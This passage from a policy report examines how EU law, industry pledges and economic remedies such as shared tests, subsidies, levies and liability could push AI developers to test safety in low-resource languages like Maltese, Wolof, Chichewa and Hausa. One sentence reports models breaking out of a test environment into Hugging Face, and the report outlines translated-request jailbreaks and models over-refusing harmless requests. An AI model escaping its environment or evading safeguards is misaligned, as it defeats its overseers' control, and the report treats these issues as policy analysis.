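A different set of rules covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets public benefits or sort emergency calls. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train and test these systems must reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use them, as far as the system's purpose requires. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about language. A system for sorting emergency calls in Malta would be hard to justify if nobody had tested it on calls in Maltese.

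The company that supplies the high-risk system has to comply, and it often isn't the company that developed the underlying model. A small software firm in Valletta could face much the same fixed cost as OpenAI would, with far less revenue to cover it. The firm can avoid the cost by limiting the system's purpose. For example, because English is also an official language of Malta, it could specify that its software for screening job applications is for applications in English. Article 10(4) could then leave Maltese speakers with fewer products instead of safer ones. Limiting the language is less realistic for emergency calls, where the operator can't choose which language the caller speaks.

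These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, benefits and asylum. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Many of the models sold today will be retired before the rules apply.

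The Omnibus left Article 10(4) unchanged but strengthened the position of companies that build on someone else's model. A company supplying a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the model's developer on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The Valletta firm could use this to ask for any test results in Maltese.

### Maltese, Wolof and Chichewa

Three languages show how these rules would apply. Maltese is an official EU language. Wolof is the most widely spoken language in Senegal, and many Senegalese migrants in France, Italy and Spain speak it. Chichewa has more than ten million speakers, mostly in Malawi and neighbouring countries, but almost none in the EU.

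The table gives the most plausible reading of the rules. Neither the Act nor the Code settles these cases explicitly.

| Situation | Maltese | Wolof | Chichewa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone translates a request for help with a major cyberattack | Strong case for testing | Strong case for testing | Strong case for testing |
| Someone uses a model to manipulate voters in the language | Good case for testing | Weak case | Almost no case if the voters are outside the EU |
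| A model writes a scam message that costs one speaker $300 | Weak case | Weak case | Almost no case |
| A company sells a high-risk system for use with speakers in the EU | Article 10(4) applies | Article 10(4) applies | Article 10(4) would apply, but few such systems are likely |

The number of speakers hardly matters in the first row. An attacker in Berlin can translate a request into Chichewa as easily as into Maltese and ask for the answer in English. The harm could occur in the EU, so Appendix 3.3 applies to all three languages. A developer can't test every language, but it can test those in which its safeguards are most likely to fail. Chichewa is a reasonable candidate because models may soon become more fluent in it, now that the World Bank's project in Malawi has made much more speech data available.

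Maltese differs from the other languages in the second row because Malta has its own national elections, six seats in the European Parliament and a vote among the EU's governments. A campaign that changed the result of a Maltese election could affect the whole EU, even though it targeted few people. The official status of Maltese doesn't set it apart here, because the Code doesn't mention official status.

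The risk in Maltese is also arguably specific to advanced models. Many older models can write persuasive English, but if only the newest models can write convincing Maltese, the ability to manipulate Maltese speakers is new. This argument should apply to many low-resource languages, but the effect on the EU would still have to be significant. A significant effect is harder to show for Wolof, since many of its speakers in Europe are foreign citizens who can't vote in national elections there.

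The scam in the third row harms its victim but probably isn't a systemic risk. Thousands of such scams might be one, since the Code includes economic security among its examples. A developer could reply that scams don't require one of the most advanced models. The focus on systemic risk leaves out much of the harm in the earlier Hausa example.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems could help Wolof speakers more than its rules on models do. If an Italian authority uses AI to judge whether a Wolof speaker's asylum statement is reliable, the system's data should reflect Wolof speakers. Translating the statement is less clearly covered. The high-risk rules generally exclude systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, and one of the Act's recitals gives the translation of initial documents as an example, although a mistranslation can decide a case. Migrasia, which found migrant workers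 harmed by unreliable AI translation, works on a very similar problem.

The Act gives people in Malawi almost no direct protection. They may benefit indirectly because developers generally sell the same model everywhere, a form of what lawyers call the Brussels effect. If a developer protects Europe by making its model refuse requests in Chichewa for help with cyberattacks, the model will also refuse them in Malawi. But EU law gives the developer no reason to learn what a typical scam in Malawi looks like.

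### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't directly affect these powers.

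If a developer thought there was even a 1 in 500 chance of a €15 million fine for not testing in Maltese, the expected cost would be about €30,000, roughly the price of a test and repair in the earlier example. The Act could therefore greatly increase L, the example's term for the liability and reputational loss that a test avoids. But the developer will expect a fine only if it thinks the AI Office would treat untested languages as a breach, and so far it has little reason to think so.

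The AI Office's first actions were about subjects other than small languages. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

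Events that summer largely explain the focus on security. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Even before the powers took effect, Borak expected the AI Office to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers (2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). Weak safeguards in small languages would fit that description, since they affect many developers and can help attackers.

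The AI Office can also test models itself. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July, including how it gets access to models through their programming interfaces. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run them, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies which languages to use. It is unclear whether the evaluations that the AI Office buys from contractors cover more than one language. If they cover only English, the Commission could learn almost nothing about how well a model refuses dangerous requests in Maltese.

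Testing in the EU's official languages would be affordable. At the prices in the earlier budget, a first test of one model in the 23 official languages other than English would cost about $121,000 to $886,000, and testing another model would cost $16,000 to $189,000. A test limited to translated attacks could cost less if it used fewer requests, but tests involving weapons would need more expensive experts.

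Staff may be scarcer than money. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit, and a Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

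The reports that developers send to the AI Office may not show a problem in a small language either. They must include all relevant evaluation results, but a developer can combine languages into one score, as Anthropic does in its system card. They must also include at least five random examples from each relevant test. If a test covers seven languages equally, there is a 46 percent chance that none of the five examples is in a given language. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but its staff would have to think to do so.

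National authorities will enforce many of the rules on high-risk systems, including systems that border authorities supply. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the contact point for this work, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Wolof speaker in the asylum example may therefore have to wait longer for effective enforcement than the postponed dates suggest.

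### The proposals from 2024

Before the Code was written, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange proposed making the language requirement explicit. Developers of models with systemic risk would report how capable their models are in all 24 official EU languages, and how vulnerable they are to translated attacks in every language, official or not.

To support the case, Kanepajs and colleagues tested five leading models from 2024 in the 24 languages. They sent each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests per language, translated with Google Translate, and had GPT-4o mini classify the answers. They then estimated how the chance of a harmful answer changed with the amount of web text in a language:

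*chance of a harmful answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log of the language's share of web text))*

A negative b means the model is less safe in languages with less text. The estimate was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, and both results were unlikely to be due to chance. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a tenfold drop in a language's share of web text would raise a 5 percent rate of harmful answers to about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 7.5 percent for Mistral. Claude, Gemini and Llama showed no clear relationship. None of the five models refused harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

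The test produced 24,000 answers and cost $134.54, or about $1.12 for each combination of model and language. That is hundreds of times less than the cheapest rerun in the earlier budget, mainly because an AI judge did the grading. But machine translation made the test less accurate. The researchers checked 19 harmful requests that a model had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless.

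Kanepajs and colleagues also suggest that unequal safety standards across languages could violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language and requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. The Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law, but it generally doesn't bind private companies directly. Their argument therefore better supports the Commission writing a language requirement than a court finding that a developer has already broken one.

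The final Code includes neither of the paper's two proposed reporting requirements. It does include something close to another of the paper's proposals, to give outside evaluators more access than customers have. Evaluators can receive technical details from inside the model where appropriate. Other researchers had asked for this too, so its inclusion doesn't show that the paper influenced the Code. The remaining proposals would have used public money and consultation, for example to build data for low-resource languages and to ask citizens what they want from multilingual AI.

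A requirement to report on attacks in "all languages" would have been hard to write into the Code. At the lowest price in the earlier budget, a first test in 7,000 languages would cost each developer about $37 million, and for many of those languages nobody could find enough graders. Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that a complete test may be impossible because people can also mix languages.

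The AI Office could use its existing powers to ask each provider of a model with systemic risk which languages it used to test its safeguards, and to request separate results for each language.

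## Shared tests, disclosure, subsidies and liability as remedies

In the earlier example, a developer that tests and repairs its model in Hausa spends $30,000 and gains $13,800 in a year, while the public gains $77,800. To get the developer to do the work, a remedy has to close the $16,200 gap between its spending and its gain. The remedy can lower the cost of the work, increase what the developer earns from it, or increase what the developer loses by neglecting it. The benefit figures are illustrative, so the sums below show only roughly how strong each remedy would have to be, and real markets could differ a lot.

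### Shared public tests

About $17,400 of the $30,000 pays for translated requests, grading rules and other material that any developer could reuse, and each developer would rather wait for another to pay for it. If a government or foundation paid for this material, the developer's cost would fall to $12,600. That is slightly less than the developer would gain from testing, so it would have a commercial reason to test in Hausa once a year.

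Splitting the bill among developers works less well. Five developers would pay $3,480 each, bringing each one's first-year cost to $16,080. Over three years, with one test and repair a year, each would spend $41,280 to gain $41,400. Few companies would bother for a net gain of $120, so the shared material probably needs outside money at the start.

MLCommons members jointly choose the languages for AILuminate, the industry's shared test. It covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, and its makers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Tamil and Malay are encouraging choices, but the plan includes no African language. A foundation that wanted a Hausa version could pay MLCommons to add one, which would probably be cheaper than setting up a new organisation.

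Shared tests leak into training data, so somebody has to keep part of each test private. The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes could do this, because they have public funding, know local experts and can store sensitive material securely. An institute could run its private requests on each new model and give the developer only the scores. Kenya took part in the joint exercise led by Singapore, but most African countries have no such institute.

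The other weakness is that someone has to pay for upkeep every year, though it wouldn't cost much. Replacing a quarter of the material annually would cost about $4,350 per language, or $435,000 for 100 languages.

A single shared test can also give every developer the same blind spots. If the Hausa requests include nothing about fake visa agents, every model could score well and still help write that scam. The Forum warns about requests that mix languages or use a different script. For example, some people write Hausa in Arabic script, and a test written only in the Latin alphabet would miss any weakness in handling those requests.

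### Full, basic and minimum coverage

The Forum's three tiers (full tests, basic tests and a minimum standard) would lower the total cost by testing most languages less thoroughly. The lowest tier would also get some research funding. The Forum would choose languages for the top tier by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.

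Revenue isn't on that list, which helps Hausa and Bengali. However, choosing languages by available resources could favour those that developers already serve well.

The Forum designed the tiers for tests on weapons and cyberattacks, but they would also make ordinary safety testing cheaper. Suppose a developer runs the full 700-request test in 20 languages and a quarter-size test in 80 more, and for each of another 200 has a speaker spend an afternoon trying a few dozen requests. At the midpoint of the earlier budget, this would cost about $1.25 million, compared with about $6.6 million for full tests in all 300 languages.

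The Forum recommends testing more languages for deliberate misuse because an attacker needs only one language in which safeguards fail. Suppose each of 100 untested languages has an independent 5 percent chance of letting a dangerous request through. On average, only five languages have the weakness, so most ordinary users are unaffected. But there is a 99.4 percent chance that an attacker can find at least one.

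A tester looking for these weaknesses can use fewer requests per language. The tester can also ask for the answer in English, as an attacker would, which avoids the need for a chemist who reads Chichewa. This cheaper test would miss harms that depend on local meaning, so it can't replace the ordinary test for Chichewa speakers.

### Disclosure by language

Disclosure lets buyers see how safe a model is in their language. In the Hausa example, the repair keeps 1 percent of 9,000 paying customers from leaving. If published results raised that share to 2.5 percent, the developer would recover its $30,000. Few individuals read safety reports, so most of the effect would have to come from banks, hospitals and other organisations that compare suppliers.

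The Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and method of attack, and showing how often graders disagreed. A useful report would also give the model version, the date, the number of requests and the rate of over-refusal. Developers would bear the cost of publishing this, which is almost nothing if they already have the results.

A disclosure rule that covers only existing results could discourage testing, as the EU's documentation duty could. The rule should therefore require developers to mark each untested language "not tested". A public table of results could also show attackers which languages are weakest, so developers may need time to fix serious weaknesses before publishing.

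California's *SB 53* (2025) already requires a small part of this disclosure. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report with each new model that includes the languages it supports, but they don't have to give a safety result for each language. The law's risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so they don't cover smaller harms such as a $300 scam in Hausa.

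New York has since brought its law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has a section on transparency and appears to require much the same list of languages. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will look at Hausa only when the framework covers it.

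A state could make its list of languages much more useful by adding a column showing whether the developer has tested the model's safety in each one. Without that column, a customer may take "supported" to mean "tested". A developer worried about this misreading could remove languages from the list without changing the model.

### The New Delhi pledge

A shared pledge could reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release to test in a language such as Hausa, because every developer would be testing in it. The most relevant pledge is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's government announced on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit.

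The companies made two promises, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). By the next summit, they will publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI. They will also "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but can choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. This includes working with local groups on tests for underrepresented languages.

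The second promise concerns capabilities, so a company could keep it by testing general knowledge in Hindi. It sets no minimum number of languages and no deadline for the tests. The usage statistics could be more useful for safety. If companies break them down by language, funders will be able to see how many people use each model in Hausa.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, according to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026). The list doesn't name any Chinese developer or xAI, whose Grok models had the highest unsafe-response rates in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme that is also voluntary.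 The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge a massive step forward but point out that it is nonbinding and could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluations and regular publication of detailed results. They also object that companies offering access to researchers can choose their own evaluators. Their worry about a nonbinding pledge is reasonable, because companies varied widely in how well they kept the voluntary promises made to the White House in 2023.

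Others disagreed about how much the pledge achieved. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped binding agreements would follow (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, complained that the official outcome left out many of the risks discussed at the summit. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the summits have moved from safety towards adoption since the first one in 2023.

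Some of the signatories' most relevant work began before the pledge. Anthropic had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages and was working with Indian organisations on tests in subjects such as farming and law. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, which the company developed with 261 experts and released in November 2025. Both sets of tests measure how useful a model is, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

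The September system cards show little sign of more safety testing since the pledge. Hindi is still the only Indian language in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, and OpenAI doesn't name the languages in its main tests. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several signatories, cited the pledge in its July advice on multilingual tests, but this doesn't show that companies have done more testing. Companies may have done work they haven't published, and they still have until the Geneva summit to report it.

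### The UN dialogue

Governments had another chance to act in July 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, Schlaepfer urged governments to press for language-specific checks before models are released and to agree on which languages to help first.

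The dialogue couldn't impose either idea. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the dialogue produces nothing binding and that its final summary has less political weight because governments don't negotiate it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement, including the need to build capacity and to protect human rights. Languages appear only in a general mention of AI's "linguistic" implications.

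The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) calls for localised evaluations, better data on underrepresented languages, and research funding for multilingual societies.

The meeting produced an improved online directory of the UN's AI projects. Only 87 of 623 projects to build AI capacity involve more than one UN body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A directory could help agencies avoid paying twice for a test in the same language, but it provides no money for tests. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

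### Tax credits and the orphan drug precedent

The United States tried to solve a similar problem in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The Act now covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It gave companies grants, help with designing trials, and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter from 2018. It also barred regulators from approving a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease for seven years.

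In the decade before the Act, companies marketed about ten drugs for rare diseases. By the end of 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved treatments for 392 rare diseases. Not all of this improvement is due to the Act, and the approved treatments cover only about 5 percent of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases. A tax credit makes a small market more attractive but does little when there is almost no market. The economist Wesley Yin found in 2008 that the Act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a one-off increase for the rarest.

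A tax credit for safety testing would probably have the same limitation. A 50 percent credit would reduce the developer's cost in Hausa to $15,000, still more than the $13,800 it gains. The credit would have to be at least 54 percent for the developer to break even. For Icelandic, which the developer tests anyway, the 50 percent credit would cost taxpayers $15,000 without adding any testing. For Warlpiri, a credit for less than the full cost would make little difference.

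Critics of the Orphan Drug Act found that companies collected its benefits for drugs that were never neglected. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs were medicines the FDA had first approved for the mass market, such as the cholesterol drug Crestor. AI developers could likewise claim a credit for safety tests they already run in Hindi or Arabic.

The Act's definition of rarity is also a poor model for languages. A credit for languages with under a million speakers would cover Icelandic and Maltese but exclude Hausa, which has 94 million. A second provision in the Act covers more common diseases when a company can't expect to recover its costs. That is much closer to the problem with Hausa, but companies have hardly ever used the provision.

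Buprenorphine shows how hard it is to predict a market. In 1994, the FDA gave it orphan status as a treatment for opioid addiction, accepting that it would not recover its costs. Medicines based on it later earned over $1 billion a year, and the FDA withdrew the status for that use in 2019. Hausa could also become a profitable market as incomes rise, so a subsidy should end, or the developer should repay it, once revenue passes a set level.

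The Orphan Drug Act's protection from competitors wouldn't work for safety. If only one company could offer a safe model in Hausa for seven years, everyone using another model would remain at risk. Exclusivity is also profitable only when someone can pay high prices. Many orphan drugs cost over $100,000 per patient a year, and insurers usually pay most of that, but Hausa speakers have no equivalent of an insurer to pay for a safe model.

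### Prizes and advance purchase

A funder can avoid paying for wasted effort by paying only for results. It could offer $20,000 to any developer whose model answers fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests in Hausa and refuses few harmless ones. That would more than cover the $16,200 gap, and the funder wouldn't need to know what the work cost.

A model can pass a small test by luck. If the funder uses 200 private requests and sets the limit at 5 percent, a model with a true failure rate of 7 percent will pass about one time in six. A developer that entered six slightly different versions would have roughly a two-in-three chance of winning with at least one. The funder should therefore limit the number of entries or use a larger test.

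A prize can also reward work that was already done. Since 2007, the United States has given companies that develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases a voucher for faster review of another drug. Novartis received the first one in 2009 for a malaria drug that it had been selling in other countries for years. If GPT-5.2's successors are already safe in Hausa, a prize for them would change nothing, so a funder should first run a quick test to see which models need work.

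Another option is to promise to buy the product before it exists. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to supplement the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Millions of children got the vaccine, but the aid group Doctors Without Borders complained that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had suitable vaccines.

For Hausa, a donor could promise to buy subscriptions for health workers from developers that pass a test. If each subscription costs $240 a year and $120 of that is profit, 135 subscriptions would close the gap for one developer. They would cost the donor $32,400, about twice as much as a subsidy alone, but would also give 135 health workers access for a year.

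### Public procurement and access to data

A government that already plans to buy AI services can get the same result at almost no extra cost. If it accepts only suppliers that publish good safety results in Hausa, a contract for 135 subscriptions is enough for a supplier to recover the cost of the test. Procurement addresses two of the causes of underinvestment, because a large buyer can check a model's quality and credibly threaten to leave.

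Poor countries buy less, though, and many of their governments work in English or French. A Nigerian ministry might not ask for a Hausa test because its own staff don't need one. Small buyers that set demanding conditions could also drive suppliers away. A large market such as India, which Nolan notes is already Anthropic's second-largest, has much more bargaining power.

Schlaepfer suggests that smaller language communities could use their data as leverage. Archives and broadcasters could let developers use their recordings only in return for better performance and safety in the language. In Malawi, the broadcasters that supplied Chichewa audio to the World Bank's project could have asked for a published safety test in Chichewa. This works only before the data become freely available, and only if developers want them enough to accept such terms. Schlaepfer therefore sees the UN dialogue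 as a place to form coalitions with more bargaining power.

### A levy on developers

A levy addresses free riding by making every developer contribute. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year and a public fund pays to test all of them in 100 languages. At $4,450 per test, this would cost $17.8 million a year once the reusable material exists. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.02 percent would cover it and leave about $2 million for upkeep. The levy would pay for finding problems, but the developers would still have to pay for repairs.

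Raising the money may be easier than spending it well. Many countries charge phone companies a similar levy to pay for coverage in poor and remote areas. A 2013 study for the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, found more than $11 billion unspent across 64 of these funds. Over a third of the funds had never paid out any money. The GSMA had a reason to look for waste, since its members pay the levies. Still, a language fund could easily leave money unspent too if it can't find enough graders.

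No international body has the power to collect such a levy, and the United States, home to most of the largest developers, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the New Delhi summit. A voluntary fund is more realistic. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, according to The Asia Group. The annual testing above would cost 0.6 percent of that. Governments would first have to contribute the money, though, and many other projects would compete for it.

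### Liability

The Hausa repair prevents $54,000 of harm a year to users and third parties. Courts would have to make the developer pay for 30 percent of that harm to close the $16,200 gap. If only one victim in 100 recovers the loss, as in the earlier example, the developer pays for 1 percent.

Courts could make up for the missing cases by awarding more in each successful one. With one successful claim in 100, a payment of $9,000 per claim would close the gap. Many legal systems limit or forbid damages so far above the actual loss, and the other victims would still get nothing.

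A law could instead shift the burden of proof. A developer that offers a model in Hausa without testing it in that language might have to show that the model didn't contribute to a harm, while one with a recent, satisfactory test would have the usual protections. This would reward testing itself. But a victim would still have to identify the model behind a scam message, which is often impossible. Civil society groups at the UN dialogue asked governments to work on the related problem of tracing a harm to a particular design choice.

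Existing reforms leave some losses uncovered. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and make some defects easier to prove. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as money sent to a scammer. Liability is therefore more promising for dangerous medical advice from a chatbot in Hausa than for scams, because the advice can cause injury and the user knows which model gave it.

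### Refusing more requests or dropping the language

A developer could meet many of these duties cheaply by making its model refuse more requests. GPT-OSS-20B would satisfy a rule based only on harmful answers, even though it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues.

Even a little over-refusal can cancel out the benefit of a repair. The Hausa repair prevents $54,000 of harm among 900,000 users, or 6 cents per user. If the repaired model refuses enough harmless questions to cost the average user more than 6 cents a year, the public would be better off without the repair, unless other developers can reuse the lessons from it. Any duty, prize or contract should therefore limit over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

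The developer could also drop the language. In the example, its 9,000 Hausa subscribers bring in $1.08 million a year. Testing and repairing even four new models a year would cost only $67,800, so the developer would lose money by dropping Hausa. Its ten Warlpiri subscribers bring in $1,200 a year, so it would drop Warlpiri rather than pay for a $30,000 test. A threat to withdraw is therefore most credible for the smallest languages, where a full test isn't worth its cost anyway.

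The developer has less reason to keep offering Hausa if free users are expensive to serve. If each of the 891,000 free users costs more than $1.21 a year, the developer already loses money on the language, and a new duty could prompt it to end free access in Hausa. Large or unpredictable damages could have the same effect, because a company can't easily budget for them.

Technology companies sometimes carry out such threats. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google kept news and agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. A government can't assume a developer is bluffing, particularly if the country's market is small.

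A developer can drop a language such as Hausa by blocking requests in it, or by removing it from the list of supported languages and leaving the model unchanged. Blocking takes the service away from people who rely on it, and may fail when they mix Hausa with English. Removing Hausa from the list is cheaper but worse for safety, because people would go on using a model that nobody has tested in their language.

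A rule can prevent the second option by basing test requirements on actual use instead of the developer's list. It could require a full test once 100,000 people a month use a model in a language, a basic test above 10,000, and a few dozen test requests below that. A developer could then avoid the full test in Hausa only by giving up most of its Hausa users. Testing in Warlpiri would take an afternoon and cost about $200, so the developer would have little reason to stop serving the language.

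Subsidies, prizes and procurement give developers no reason to drop a language, since dropping it would lose them the money. Procurement also discourages over-refusal, because staff who need the chatbot for their work will complain when it refuses ordinary questions.

| Remedy | Main cause it addresses | Who pays | Most likely failure | Can a developer refuse more or drop the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
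| Shared public tests | High fixed cost, free riding | Governments, foundations or a consortium | Leaks, no money for upkeep | Refuse more, unless the test includes harmless requests |
| Tiers of coverage | High fixed cost | Developers | Serious problems missed in the lower tiers | Less reason to drop small languages |
| Disclosure by language | Buyers can't see safety | Developers | Few people read the results | Both, if the rule relies on a list of supported languages |
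| Voluntary pledges | Fear of falling behind competitors | Developers | Vague promises, missing companies | Both |
| Tax credits | High fixed cost | Taxpayers | Money for tests that developers would run anyway | Refuse more |
| Prizes and advance purchase | Too little revenue | Governments or foundations | Rewards for luck or old work | Neither, if the terms limit over-refusal |
| Public procurement | Too little revenue, buyers can't see safety | Public buyers, if prices rise | Weak bargaining power | Dropping is possible if the contract is small |
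| Levy on developers | Free riding | Developers | Unspent money, no body to collect it | Refuse more; little reason to drop if the levy doesn't depend on languages |
| Liability | Harm to users and third parties | Developers and their insurers | Victims can't trace the harm | Both, especially if damages are unpredictable |
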